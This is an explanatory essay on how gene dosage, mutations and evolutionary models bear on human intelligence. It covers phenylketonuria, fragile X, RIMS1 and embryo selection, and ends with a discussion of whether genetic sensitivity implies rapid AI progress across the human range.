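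The flux model applies best to enzymes that make or break down chemicals. *Allele Interaction*, a paper on how the two copies of a gene combine, argues that the model has difficulty explaining why some mutations are dominant. The model also assumes that a carrier has exactly half the normal enzyme activity, though a cell might compensate for the missing copy. Many of the genes behind dominant intellectual disability make proteins that regulate other genes or proteins. More of such a protein is not necessarily better, so these genes need a different model.

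### Gene products near their best level

Let x be the amount of a gene's product, with 1 as the normal amount, and let m be the amount that would give the highest ability. Near a maximum, most smooth curves look like a parabola, so

ability = highest ability − k(x − m)²

where k measures how much the amount matters. A person with one copy of the gene has x = 0.5, and a person with three copies has x = 1.5. The table gives the change in ability compared with a person who has two copies.

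| Best amount (m) | One copy | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.25k | −0.25k |
| 0.90 | −0.15k | −0.35k |
| 0.75 | 0 | −0.50k |
| 0.50 | +0.25k | −0.75k |

If the normal amount is already the best, losing a copy and gaining one do equal harm. If the normal amount is slightly too high, losing a copy still does harm because the amount then falls too low. Losing a copy helps only when the best amount is less than three quarters of the normal one. A 10 percent reduction could therefore raise ability even if having one copy too few or too many causes harm. DYRK1A causes disability in both cases, but its level in most people need not be exactly the best.

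### Deletions and duplications in 258,000 people

In *Mirror effect of genomic deletions and duplications on cognitive ability*, Kumar, Kazem and colleagues (2025) tested how common such effects are across the genome. Their preprint covers about 258,000 people from six general-population studies, more than 90 percent of them from UK Biobank. They looked for deletions and duplications longer than 50,000 DNA letters, and about 8 percent of participants had one that covered all of at least one analyzed gene.

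Most of these changes are so rare that nobody can measure their effects individually. Kumar and colleagues therefore grouped 13,678 genes into 180 overlapping sets, each containing the genes that are especially active in one region of the cerebral cortex. For each set, they calculated how much a person's cognitive score changed with the number of deleted or duplicated genes in the set, while adjusting for changes to genes outside it.

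| Result | Deletions | Duplications |
|---|---|---|
| Sets associated with lower ability | 128 of 180 | 112 of 180 |
| Sets associated with higher ability | 0 | 0 |
| Largest average effect, in standard deviations | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| The same effect in IQ points | −1.8 | −0.9 |

No gene set was associated with significantly higher ability when deleted or duplicated. But only 41 percent of the sets were associated with lower ability in both cases. Another 51 percent were associated with lower ability in only one case, and the remaining 8 percent in neither.

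A nonsignificant result does not prove that a change is harmless, so the 51 percent could partly reflect a lack of data. However, the gene sets with the largest effects when deleted tended to have the smallest when duplicated (r = −0.37), which chance alone would rarely produce. Deletions did the most harm in sets linked to brain regions for movement and the senses, and duplications in sets linked to association regions, which combine different kinds of information. The pattern persisted when the researchers grouped genes by cell type, by the stage of development at which they are active, or by constraint (how strongly natural selection acts against damage to them).

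This one-sided sensitivity could arise because the normal amount of a gene's product is off-centre, as in the table's third row, or because the curve is steep on one side and flat on the other, as the relationship between FMRP and IQ appears to be. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it compares only deletions, duplications and the normal number of copies.

The 180 gene sets overlap too much to count as independent tests. Each gene belongs to 52 of them on average, and a typical set contains nearly 4,000 genes. Most participants were also middle-aged or older, and many took only UK Biobank's two-minute reasoning test. The effect sizes nevertheless agree with those in *Copy-number variants and polygenic risk for intelligence confer risk for autism*, which covered only genes under strong constraint. In people without autism, deletions of these genes had an effect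 of −0.11 standard deviations, and duplications had an effect of −0.06.

The effects of individual variants differ from these averages. In *The interplay between genomic copy number variants, sleep, and cognition*, Poulain, Tesfaye and colleagues (2025) examined variants at 29 places in the genome in UK Biobank participants. Thirteen lowered general cognitive ability, while a deletion of the gene ZNF92 raised it by 0.06 standard deviations, or about 1 IQ point. The p-value for this gain was 0.019, which is weak evidence in a study that tested so many variants.

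Cognitive ability also responds to gene dosage differently from some other traits. In 2011 Sébastien Jacquemont and colleagues reported that people with one copy of 16p11.2, a segment of chromosome 16, tend to be obese (a deletion), while people with three copies tend to be underweight (a duplication). But Kendall and colleagues found that both the deletion and the duplication were among the variants most harmful to cognitive scores.

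*Determinants of pleiotropy and monotonic gene dosage responses across human traits* (Kazem, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) looked for such patterns in 43 traits and about 500,000 UK Biobank participants. It found 1,916 combinations of a trait and a gene set in which deletions, duplications or both had a significant effect. In about 85 percent of these, only deletions or only duplications had a significant effect. Both changed the trait in the same direction in 11 percent and in opposite directions in 4 percent. Opposite responses were less common for traits related to the brain than for others.

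### Fisher's geometric model

A mutation can improve one trait and still do harm overall. In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed a geometric model of this problem. He represented an organism as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each trait. One point, the optimum, is the combination of traits with the highest fitness, or reproductive success. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up closer to the optimum.

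With two traits, the model can be drawn as a circle with the optimum at its centre and the organism on its edge, at a distance z from the centre. A mutation helps if it moves the organism inside the circle. For a very small step, the edge is almost a straight line, so about half of all directions lead inside. A step longer than the diameter, 2z, always lands outside. Fisher compared this to focusing a microscope: a tiny random adjustment has nearly an even chance of sharpening the image, but a large one will almost certainly blur it.

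The number of traits enters through the angle θ between the mutation's direction and the direct line to the optimum. By the law of cosines, the new distance squared is

z² − 2rz cos θ + r²

This is smaller than z² only if cos θ is greater than r/2z. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is usually almost at right angles to any particular line. The value of cos θ then follows roughly a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. The chance that the mutation helps is therefore

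1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The table applies the formula to an organism with 100 traits and a mutation of size 0.2, at three distances from the optimum.

| Distance to the optimum (z) | r√n / 2z | Chance that the mutation helps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 46% |
| 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.1% |

The same mutation is almost as likely to help as to harm when the organism is far from the optimum, but almost never helps when the organism is close to it. The chance that a mutation helps also falls as the number of traits rises. At a distance of 1 from the optimum, that chance is 31 percent with 25 traits, 16 percent with 100 and 0.1 percent with 900.

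Helpful mutations also tend to have smaller effects than harmful ones. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses a version of the model in which performance equals minus half the squared distance to the optimum. Mutation effects then roughly follow a normal curve with a mean of −r²/2 and a standard deviation of rz/√n. In the table's middle row, both the average loss and the standard deviation are 0.02. The 16 percent of mutations that help raise performance by about 0.010 on average, and the rest lower it by about 0.026. The average effect does not depend on z, so it is still a loss of 0.02 in the first row, where nearly half of all mutations help.

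Fisher's model suits genes that affect many processes, as genes active in the brain seem to do. Kazem and colleagues found that deletions and duplications of these genes affected a larger share of the 43 traits than changes to other genes did, even after they allowed for differences in constraint. The model also suggests why single-gene disorders differ from common variants. Disabling a gene such as FMR1 is a long step that will almost certainly miss the optimum, while a common variant that slightly alters a gene's activity is a short step that could help or harm.

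*Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* tested one of the model's predictions by comparing virus populations grown with and without the drug oseltamivir. The drug changes which traits are best for the virus, so it should move the optimum further away and leave more room for improvement. The largest advantage from a single mutation was 0.288 with the drug and 0.117 without it, and the average advantage of helpful mutations was 0.026 with the drug and 0.016 without it. These results fit the model, but a virus is far simpler than a brain.

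The percentages in the table are illustrations, because nobody can count n or measure z for a person. *The geometry and genetics of hybridization* says that a few of the model's traits might correspond to measurable ones, but that it is usually a mistake to interpret all of them that way. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* notes that Fisher gave the chance that a mutation of a given size is beneficial but did not discuss how common each size is. The formula alone therefore cannot predict what share of all mutations are harmful. The model also has only one optimum. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* says the model normally assumes that a mutation changes an organism's traits in the same way whatever other genes the organism has. The mouse experiments on Down syndrome suggest that this assumption may be wrong for genes that affect learning.

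### The optimum for reproduction and the optimum for intelligence

Natural selection favours intelligence only as far as it contributes to reproductive success, so a brain near its evolutionary optimum is not necessarily near the highest intelligence its design allows. Some changes could raise intelligence but bring a disadvantage, such as the extra energy a larger brain uses.

Fisher's model can represent this with a second optimum, the combination of traits that gives the highest intelligence. Suppose a person is 0.33 units from the optimum for reproduction but 10 units from the optimum for intelligence. The formula then gives a mutation of size 0.2 a 0.1 percent chance of increasing reproductive success and a 46 percent chance of increasing intelligence. The theory is therefore a strong reason to expect most sizeable mutations to reduce reproductive success, but a weaker reason to expect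 them to reduce intelligence.

The average person is some distance from the second optimum, since many people with brains of the same general design score well above average. Kazem and colleagues suggest that the population average is often the best value for many bodily traits, but rarely for cognition and mental health.

Deletions and duplications could do harm on average even if the distance from the optimum were long. Kumar and colleagues measured averages over thousands of genes, and in Fisher's model the average effect is negative at any distance. In the table's first row, 46 percent of mutations help, yet the average over 1,000 independent mutations would be −0.02, with a standard error of about 0.006 (0.2/√1,000). Nearly every large gene set would then show a loss, even though almost half of the individual changes in it were gains. Losing or gaining a whole copy of a gene is also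 a large step, which can overshoot an improvement that a smaller change would have achieved.

The two optima probably share most basic requirements, such as progenitor cells that divide on schedule and synapses that respond to signals. Severe damage to these functions moves a person away from both optima, so the theory is most reliable for the kind of change that causes the disorders in earlier sections. It is much less informative about small changes to a healthy brain. Researchers have to measure those changes one at a time to find out how often they raise intelligence.

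## The search for single changes that raise intelligence

No known genetic change raises a person's intelligence by anything like the 50 IQ points that untreated phenylketonuria can take away. The best human candidate comes from one British family, and the clearest gains have been in laboratory mice. Single changes that produce large gains may be impossible, or just too rare for anyone to have found one.

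### People with extremely high intelligence

If a single genetic change could greatly raise intelligence, people who have it should be among the highest scorers. *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* (Spain, Pedroso and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,409 very able Americans with 3,253 members of a Minnesota twin study. The able group came from a Duke University programme for gifted children and had taken college entrance exams at age 12 instead of the usual 18.

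From the exam results, Spain and colleagues estimated an average IQ of 176. But they also placed the group in the top 3 in 10,000 of the population, which begins at an IQ of about 151 on a normal curve. *Fine mapping genetic associations between the HLA region and extremely high intelligence*, a follow-up with nearly the same people, gives the cut-off as 147. The children were exceptional, but an exact IQ means little when there is hardly anyone to compare them with.

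A sample like this makes a large effect easy to detect. Suppose one person in 100,000 has a variant that raises IQ by 50 points. Nearly half of them would score above 151, so about 20 of the 1,409 high scorers would have the variant, and probably nobody in the comparison group would.

Spain and colleagues found no such variant. Their test of individual variants covered only those present in both groups, so it could have missed the one in this example. But they also pooled 104,644 rare variants by gene, which would probably have revealed it, and none of the 15,686 genes differed significantly between the groups. The strongest single result was for a variant in the gene PLXNB2 that explained about 0.16 percent of the variance. It did not replicate in two British samples totaling more than 10,000 children.

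Among the 467 rare variants that differed most between the groups, those more common in the high scorers outnumbered those more common in the comparison group by 3.4 to 1. Chance alone would have produced a ratio of 6.4 to 1, because the high scorers were the smaller group and a rare variant stands out more easily in a smaller group. The high scorers therefore had fewer distinctive rare variants than expected, which fits the view that rare changes to proteins harm intelligence more often than they help. Differences in ancestry between the groups could also have caused the shortfall.

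The study's main weakness is that it used an array instead of sequencing anyone's DNA. An array checks a fixed list of known variants, so the study could not detect a mutation that nobody had seen before. *A genome-wide association study for extremely high intelligence* (Zabaneh et al., 2018) had the same limitation. It compared 1,238 people of similarly high ability with 8,172 controls, this time looking mainly at common variants. Three variants in the gene ADAM12 passed the threshold for significance but did not replicate in studies of people in the normal range.

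Sequencing reads DNA letter by letter and can find new variants, but so far it has mostly identified genes in which damage lowers ability. In 2023 Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues reported eight genes in which rare coding variants had large effects on the cognitive performance of adults in UK Biobank. More recent work on the same volunteers linked rare damaging variants in 26 genes to lower ability, and 14 of these genes already had a known role in developmental disorders. Such studies are poorly suited to finding variants that raise ability. Many different mutations can disable a gene, so researchers can pool the people who have them, but a mutation that improves a protein may be the only one of its kind.

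However, damage to a gene can sometimes increase a trait. *The genetics of neurocognition*, the Health Research Authority's summary of a British study of families with exceptional cognitive abilities, gives the example of myostatin, a protein that limits muscle growth. People with mutations in its gene can be extraordinarily strong. If some gene similarly limits a useful process in the brain, disabling it might raise intelligence, and pooling would be a good way to find it.

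### Whether high intelligence has causes of its own

Robert Plomin, who worked on both studies of extremely able people, argues that high intelligence is continuous with the normal range. On this view, very able people have unusually many of the small genetic advantages that everyone has some of. Plomin and Deary (2014), in *Genetics and intelligence differences*, add that spouses resemble each other more in intelligence (a correlation of about 0.40) than in height or personality. Favourable variants therefore tend to accumulate in the same families, and this alone would produce more very high scorers.

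Genius may instead depend on a particular combination of genes. The psychologist David Lykken proposed this because great ability sometimes appears in families with no history of it. If Lykken was right, identical twins, who share the whole combination, should be more than twice as similar in high ability as fraternal twins. *Thinking positively* tested this with the Swedish military records of about 360,000 pairs of brothers and 9,000 pairs of twins. It concluded that the same genetic and environmental factors produce high scores and ordinary ones. But it defined high intelligence as the top 5 percent, an IQ of about 125 or higher, so a mutation that produced one genius in 100,000 people would make no visible difference to the group.

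Zabaneh and colleagues found that common genetic variants accounted for 33 percent of the liability to extremely high intelligence. The genetic correlation between extremely high intelligence and intelligence in the general population was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the same variants affect both in the same proportions.

Mutations that greatly raise intelligence are unlikely to be as common as mutations that greatly lower it. Suppose that one person in 1,000 had a mutation that raised IQ by 50 points, making such mutations roughly as common as moderate or more severe intellectual disability. About half of these people would score above 150, which is 5 in every 10,000 of the whole population. The normal curve has only about 4 in 10,000 above 150 for any reason. Most people above 150 would then score that high because of one mutation, and they would not need the favourable common variants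 that Zabaneh and colleagues found in them.

Researchers can also rule out common variants with large effects. In 2014 Dena Dubal and colleagues reported that people with one copy of a particular variant of the gene KLOTHO scored higher on cognitive tests than others, in three samples totaling 718 older adults. Newspapers reported the difference as about 6 IQ points. Roughly one person in five has this variant, so a gain of 6 points, or 0.4 standard deviations, would explain about 2.6 percent of the variance in intelligence (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4² ≈ 0.026). According to Plomin and Deary, the largest effects in a study of nearly 18,000 children explained only 0.2 percent. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals* (Savage and colleagues, 2018) linked 205 places in the genome to intelligence. Studies of that size would almost certainly have detected a common variant with an effect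 as large as the one claimed for KLOTHO.

### The family with a RIMS1 mutation

The most famous report of a large gain concerns a British family with an inherited eye disease. Affected members begin to lose their sight between the ages of 20 and 40. In 2003 researchers attributed the disease to a single changed letter in RIMS1, a gene whose protein helps nerve cells release neurotransmitter.

In *Genetic enhancement of cognition in a kindred with cone–rod dystrophy*, Sisodiya, Thompson and colleagues (2007) gave cognitive tests to five affected members of the family and four of their unaffected siblings. The affected relatives scored higher on most of the 11 measures, including vocabulary, verbal reasoning and working memory, although they were about 13 years older on average. Comparing siblings was a sensible way to allow for family background, but nine people is a very small sample. The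 researchers also looked for support in a group of older Scots, but found no association between common RIMS1 variants and verbal IQ, and none of the 24 highest scorers had a mutation that altered the RIMS1 protein. They called for further work before accepting a role for RIMS1 in human cognition.

Fifteen years later, Martin-Gutierrez, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *Dominant Cone Rod Dystrophy, Previously Assigned to a Missense Variant in RIMS1*, sequenced DNA from the family and found a mutation in another gene, PROM1, a known cause of this kind of sight loss. All the affected members they could test had it, and one affected relative did not have the RIMS1 mutation. They concluded that the PROM1 mutation fully explains the eye disease, and that if the RIMS1 mutation does improve cognition, the family inherited the two by coincidence.

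The new diagnosis weakens the original claim, which was based on comparing people with the eye disease to people without it, because the sight loss itself may have contributed to the difference. In *Enhanced Learning and Memory in Patients with CRB1 Retinopathy*, people with inherited eye diseases unrelated to the gene CRB1 also had significantly higher verbal IQs than the general population. People who cannot rely on notes and screens may train their memory, or the more able patients may be more willing to take part in research.

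Experiments on flies make an effect of RIMS1 on intelligence plausible. Paul, Dannhäuser and colleagues (2022), in *The human cognition-enhancing CORD7 mutation increases active zone number and synaptic release*, introduced the equivalent mutation into the fruit fly's version of the gene. The flies' synapses had more release sites and released neurotransmitter faster and more efficiently. But stronger release does not necessarily improve thinking, and researchers suspect that excessive signalling is one of the problems in fragile X syndrome.

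So far, the evidence that the RIMS1 mutation raises intelligence in people comes from a few members of one family, but a proper test is now possible. Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues found the mutation in more than one in 5,000 Europeans in a public database, so a collection the size of UK Biobank (about 500,000 participants) should include at least 100 people who have it. The average IQ of 100 people has a standard error of about 1.5 points (15/√100), so comparing them with other participants would probably reveal even a 5-point gain.

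### Mice with extra NR2B

In mice, researchers can add a gene and measure the result directly. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues at Princeton gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that helps synapses strengthen when two nerve cells are active together. Receptors with NR2B stay open longer. Young animals have more of them than adults, but the altered mice kept a high level into adulthood. Their synapses strengthened more after stimulation, and the mice recognised familiar objects after longer delays, learned to fear a dangerous place more strongly and found a hidden platform in a water maze sooner. They also lost the fear faster once the danger had passed, so they were not simply more fearful.

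Rats with extra NR2B also remembered objects for longer, but this is only partly independent support for the gain because Tsien's group took part in that work too. One drawback emerged in 2001, when Min Zhuo and colleagues found that the mice with extra NR2B reacted more strongly to lasting pain from inflammation. Other laboratories have since bred more than 30 kinds of mutant mice that outperform ordinary ones on some test of learning or memory.

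These mice are good evidence that a single change can improve a particular ability in a healthy brain, but not that it can raise general intelligence. A mouse that remembers everything longer may be worse off outside a cage, and there is no way to convert the gains into IQ points. In people, mutations in GRIN2B, the gene for the same protein, can cause intellectual disability and epilepsy, and some of these mutations make the receptor more active. A mutated receptor differs from extra copies of a normal one, but these patients are a reason to doubt that strengthening the receptor would reliably help.

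### Gene duplications in human evolution

Human ancestors must have acquired changes that raised intelligence, and some of those changes may have been single events. Several genes found only in humans and their extinct relatives arose when stretches of DNA were copied after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Researchers have tested three of these genes by adding them to animals or altering them in human cells.

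| Gene | What the added gene does | Test of ability |
|---|---|---|
| ARHGAP11B | More progenitor cells in mice, ferrets and marmosets; a larger, more folded cortex in marmoset fetuses | More flexible memory in mice |
| NOTCH2NL | Progenitor cells keep dividing longer before they become neurons | None |
| SRGAP2C | More connections between neurons in the mouse cortex | More mice learned to tell textures apart with their whiskers |

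ARHGAP11B is a partial copy of an older gene, and a later change of one letter gave its protein a new function. In 2020 Michael Heide, Wieland Huttner and colleagues added the gene to marmosets, which are small monkeys. For ethical reasons they ended the pregnancies before birth, so they could examine the fetuses' brains but not test the animals' ability to learn. NOTCH2NL lies in a part of chromosome 1 where both deletions and duplications can impair development. These changes also involve other genes, but they provide no evidence that more copies of NOTCH2NL would make people today more intelligent.

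SRGAP2C partly disables SRGAP2, an older protein that makes synapses mature faster. Mice with SRGAP2C grow many long-necked dendritic spines that mature slowly. These spines superficially resemble those in fragile X syndrome, yet the mice did better on a learning task. A physical change in the brain can evidently help or harm, depending on its details and timing.

These experiments support the idea that one duplication could have had a large physical effect on the brain. But nobody has compared a person who has one of these genes with an otherwise similar person who lacks it, so the gain in human intelligence is unknown. Each duplication also happened millions of years ago, and natural selection has since had time to adjust other genes to it, so it may benefit the brain much more now than it did at first. The success of these changes is also weak evidence that others like them remain available,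 because humans already have the ones that evolved.

### Why evolution has not already done it

Algernon's law is a general argument against easy gains in intelligence. It holds that if a simple change could make people much more intelligent without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already, so a simple change that does raise intelligence must have some drawback. In an early essay, Yudkowsky, who also made the narrow-range argument, named the law after Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man brilliant, but only for a while.

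Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg argued in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009) that anyone who proposes to enhance a human trait should explain why people have not already evolved the enhanced form. They called this the evolutionary optimality challenge and described several kinds of answer that could meet it.

One answer is that conditions have changed, so a change that was harmful on balance 50,000 years ago could be beneficial today. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce but matters little when food is plentiful. A large head made birth dangerous before surgeons could perform a caesarean safely. Abilities such as reading and algebra were of no use for most of human history.

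People also value intelligence for reasons other than its effect on reproduction. Fisher's model with two optima illustrated how a change can raise intelligence while reducing the number of surviving children. Someone who wants to understand physics might gladly accept that tradeoff.

Evolution may also have lacked the opportunity. At one mutation per 100 million copies, a particular DNA letter would change about once in 5,000 generations in a population of 10,000 people, who have 20,000 copies of it between them. Even a helpful mutation usually disappears by chance, because its first carrier may have few children or pass on the other copy. The chance that it spreads through the population is about 2s, where s is its reproductive advantage. With an advantage of 1 percent, that is 2 percent, so the wait for a successful mutation at that letter would be

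5,000 / 0.02 = 250,000 generations

or about seven million years at 28 years per generation, which is roughly as long as the human line has been separate from the chimpanzee's. The real population was often larger than 10,000, so this estimate may be several times too long. But it shows that evolution cannot have tested every possible improvement thoroughly, and combinations of changes that help only together are harder still to reach.

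By the same arithmetic, the world's eight billion people have 16 billion copies of each DNA letter, so a new mutation at any given letter has probably arisen in more than 100 people now alive. If one such mutation raised IQ by 50 points, a study of 1,409 people would almost certainly miss all of its few carriers. The failure to find a large gain therefore shows that such mutations are not common, but does not rule them out.

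If the RIMS1 mutation greatly improves cognition, it is now harder to explain why it has not become common. Sisodiya and colleagues suggested that loss of sight could have cancelled any evolutionary advantage of the mutation, but PROM1 now explains the sight loss. A large cognitive benefit would therefore have to come with another hidden disadvantage, or the mutation would have to be too recent to have spread.

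### Many small gains and the claim of 100 standard deviations

A large gain in intelligence could also come from combining thousands of common variants that each give a small advantage. Stephen Hsu, an American physicist who co-founded a company that tests embryos, argued in 2014 that a person with the favourable version of every relevant variant would be about 100 standard deviations above average, with an IQ of more than 1,000.

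The calculation resembles counting heads in a series of coin tosses. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and that each person has an even chance of having the favourable version of each. The average person has 5,000 favourable versions, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50

Someone with all 10,000 would have 5,000 more than average, which is 5,000/50 = 100 standard deviations. The chance of this happening naturally is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the absence of such people is no evidence against the claim.

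Hsu supports the argument with results from animal breeding. When Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from 1957 and 2005 breeding lines on the same feed, the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks. Breeders had pushed the average weight far beyond the original range without waiting for a single mutation of large effect. This breeding also did harm, since fast-growing chickens often have leg and heart problems.

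The figure of 100 holds only if these variants account for all the differences between people. If they account for a share h² of the variance, the formula for N equal variants becomes √N × √h².

| Assumptions | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 variants, all of the variance | 100 |
| 10,000 variants, 20% of the variance | 45 |
| 1,000 variants, 20% of the variance | 14 |

Even the smallest of these would be an enormous gain if the effects continued to add up. Statisticians mainly object that nobody knows whether they do. The evidence that effects are additive comes from people within about four standard deviations of the average, and a relationship that looks straight over that range may curve further out. Suppose a person with x standard deviations of genetic advantage gains only x − 0.01x². At x = 3, the curve reduces the gain by 0.09 standard deviations, or just over 1 IQ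 point, which is easy to overlook. But the gain peaks at 25 standard deviations when x = 50 and falls to zero at x = 100. Some curvature is likely, because many gene products work best at an intermediate level, and variants that each push the same process in one direction could together push it too far.

It is also unclear what 100 standard deviations would mean on a scale that only ranks people. Among eight billion people, the highest rank is only about 6.3 standard deviations above average, and beyond that there is no one to rank. A person might well be far more capable than anyone who has ever lived, but we couldn't tell from the number what they would be better at, or by how much.

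No one yet knows which variants to choose. A variant linked to intelligence may only lie near the one that affects it, and part of the variant's apparent effect may come from the family environment. In 2022 Laurence Howe and colleagues found that genetic associations with years of education shrank by nearly half when they compared siblings with each other. Current knowledge allows only modest gains. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that parents who chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise their child's expected IQ by about 2.5 points.

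## What sensitivity to damage implies about progress in AI

The disorders show that one changed DNA letter can make the difference between severe disability and ordinary ability, and the reverse of any harmful change is helpful. The narrow-range argument therefore doesn't require a mutation that turns an ordinary person into a genius. If AI systems are as sensitive to small details, a machine that performs like a severely impaired person may be one correction away from performing much better.

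### The best case for the inference

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. In phenylketonuria and many other disorders, two genomes that are almost identical produce people with very different abilities.
2. Ability can therefore depend steeply on small details of a specification.
3. AI developers also work by changing a specification, which consists of code, settings and training data.
4. A developer whose system is at the bottom of the human range may therefore need only a small change to move it far up.

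This argument is better than the original appeal to similar brains. It compares specifications, so it doesn't matter that a tiny change in DNA can lead to a large physical difference in the brain. Some experimental evidence also supports it, since switching one gene back on in mice with Rett syndrome restored much of what they had lost.

Even if every step were correct, the disorders could at most support the part of the prediction that says AI will move quickly from the bottom of the human range to the middle. Repairing a fault brings a person up to the ordinary range and no further. People treated for phenylketonuria since birth have an average IQ slightly below 100.

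Step 4 also assumes that a small change is easy to make. Design effort includes finding out which change is needed, and that can take enormous work even if the change is tiny.

### Broken rocket cars

Grace explains the difference with a yard of rocket cars that all look alike. Some can reach a few hundred miles per hour, while others barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. Mending a tank takes an afternoon, since the broken car already contains nearly all the design effort that went into the fast one. An enthusiast is building a car at home that is slower than any of them. Because the cars in the yard are so similar, the enthusiast expects the home-made car to be racing along soon after it reaches two miles per hour, but turning it into a rocket car might take two centuries.

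A person with phenylketonuria has two defective copies of the PAH gene, but the thousands of other genes that build a human brain are intact. Doctors can prevent most of the disability with a diet, without knowing how to design a brain, because they only have to protect one that will otherwise develop normally.

A harmful mutation is much easier to find with a working example for comparison. Each of the genome's three billion letters could change into any of three others, so there are about nine billion possible single-letter changes. Someone who had only the genome of a severely disabled child, and no idea what a healthy one looks like, would have to consider all of them. A geneticist who can compare the child with two healthy parents has only about 60 new mutations to consider. The harmful change is a single letter in both cases, but the comparison makes the list of candidates 150 million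 times shorter. AI developers who want to build something better than any existing system have no working example to compare it with.

As a more extreme example, Grace notes that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead person long ago and did not then quickly surpass the living. One reader objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, the most important feature of a live one. Grace agreed that this difference matters, but said she meant only that similar structure is not enough. Intelligent and unintelligent brains must also differ in important ways that their structure does not reveal. Fragile X syndrome is a less contrived example, because the brain looks almost intact at autopsy even though the person may have had a severe disability.

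The analogy fits severe disorders better than ordinary differences in intelligence. Nobody has shown that most of the common variants behind those differences are faults, so the difference between the janitor and Einstein may not be like the difference between a broken car and a working one. Grace also mentions that mutations would be informative about design if the harm they do were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent person. A mutation that greatly reduced intelligence would then be a clue to what gains are possible. The curve for FMRP in fragile X syndrome suggests that the two are not closely related, because it is steep at low levels of the protein but flat near the normal level.

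### How much the existence of variation can prove

Grace also argues that people would differ in intelligence whether or not a better brain is easy to design, because the balance between mutation and selection always leaves some harmful variants in the population.

Probabilities make the point more exact. Suppose that if intelligence were easy to improve, there would be a 0.95 chance of finding wide differences among people with similar brains. If it were hard to improve, mutation would still produce such differences, so suppose the chance is 0.90. Both numbers are only illustrations. The strength of the evidence is the ratio between them:

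0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

Updating a belief means multiplying its odds by this ratio. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that intelligence is easy rather than hard to improve would raise that to about 51 percent. Wide variation is almost certain under both hypotheses, so observing it is almost no evidence for either. If the second number were 0.10 instead of 0.90, the ratio would be 9.5 and the same person would move to about 90 percent.

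Grace notes that the strength of the inference is limited by the prior probability, m, that mutations alone can cause wide variation in intelligence. The chance of seeing wide variation is at least m if intelligence is hard to improve, and at most 1 if it is easy to improve. Seeing wide variation can therefore multiply the odds that intelligence is easy to improve by at most 1/m.

| Probability that mutation alone causes wide variation (m) | Largest possible ratio | Largest possible rise from 50% |
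|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | to 53% |
| 0.5 | 2 | to 67% |
| 0.1 | 10 | to 91% |

For the severe disorders, m is practically 1 because geneticists have identified the mutations responsible, so these disorders are no evidence about whether intelligence is easy to improve. For ordinary differences, m is lower because the harmful mutations that researchers can measure explain only a little of the variation. But the same reasoning applies to any cause of variation unrelated to design, such as differences in upbringing or common variants that spread by chance.

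AI Impacts gives two examples of facts about people that would be more informative, both about gains in intelligence. If human intelligence were rising quickly because of new improvements to the brain's architecture, such improvements could not be very hard to find. If people became much more intelligent when their brains used more energy for thinking, that would suggest that scaling alone can greatly improve a system.

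### The gap between mice and people

Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, often favours explanations based on mutation but thinks this one leaves too much out. It may explain why people differ, but the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. If AI were moving steadily along that scale, it should pass through the human range almost immediately. But in several games, computers took decades to go from mediocre to champion-level play, and mutation in humans does not explain why.

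The narrow-range argument fails despite this objection, because Grace can be right that brain similarity is poor evidence about the pace of AI even if she has no explanation for that pace. But Alexander is right that something about the scale needs explaining, and he considers several possibilities.

One explanation is that the brain is badly suited to tasks like chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a building game. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of the game's blocks, and it is very slow even though the computer is fast. Weak chess players may likewise be using very little of their brain's capacity, which would leave a wide gap between them and the best players. The explanation works less well for driving, which relies on abilities the brain evolved for, such as recognising objects and judging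 movement. When Alexander wrote in 2017, self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time at a level between the worst and best human drivers.

Another possibility is that a machine is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its overall performance happens to fall within the human range. Alexander accepts that this occurs but finds it odd that the average falls there so often.

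Alexander thinks the best explanation of the data is that the human range really is enormous. He invents a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the less able man in Yudkowsky's diagram 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The less able man is far above the chimpanzee, but most of the distance from mouse to Einstein lies between him and Einstein. Alexander supposes that an AI project takes five years to reach the chimpanzee's score. The table shows how much longer it would take to reach the human scores if progress continued at the same four points a year, or if the score doubled every five years.

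| Level | Score | Years after chimpanzee level, steady progress | Years after chimpanzee level, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able man | 50 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Average person | 100 | 20 | 11.6 |
| Einstein | 200 | 45 | 16.6 |

Crossing the human range would take 37.5 years with steady progress and 10 years with doubling. The predicted time therefore depends on how progress changes over time as well as on the width of the range, and the similarity of human brains doesn't determine either of these.

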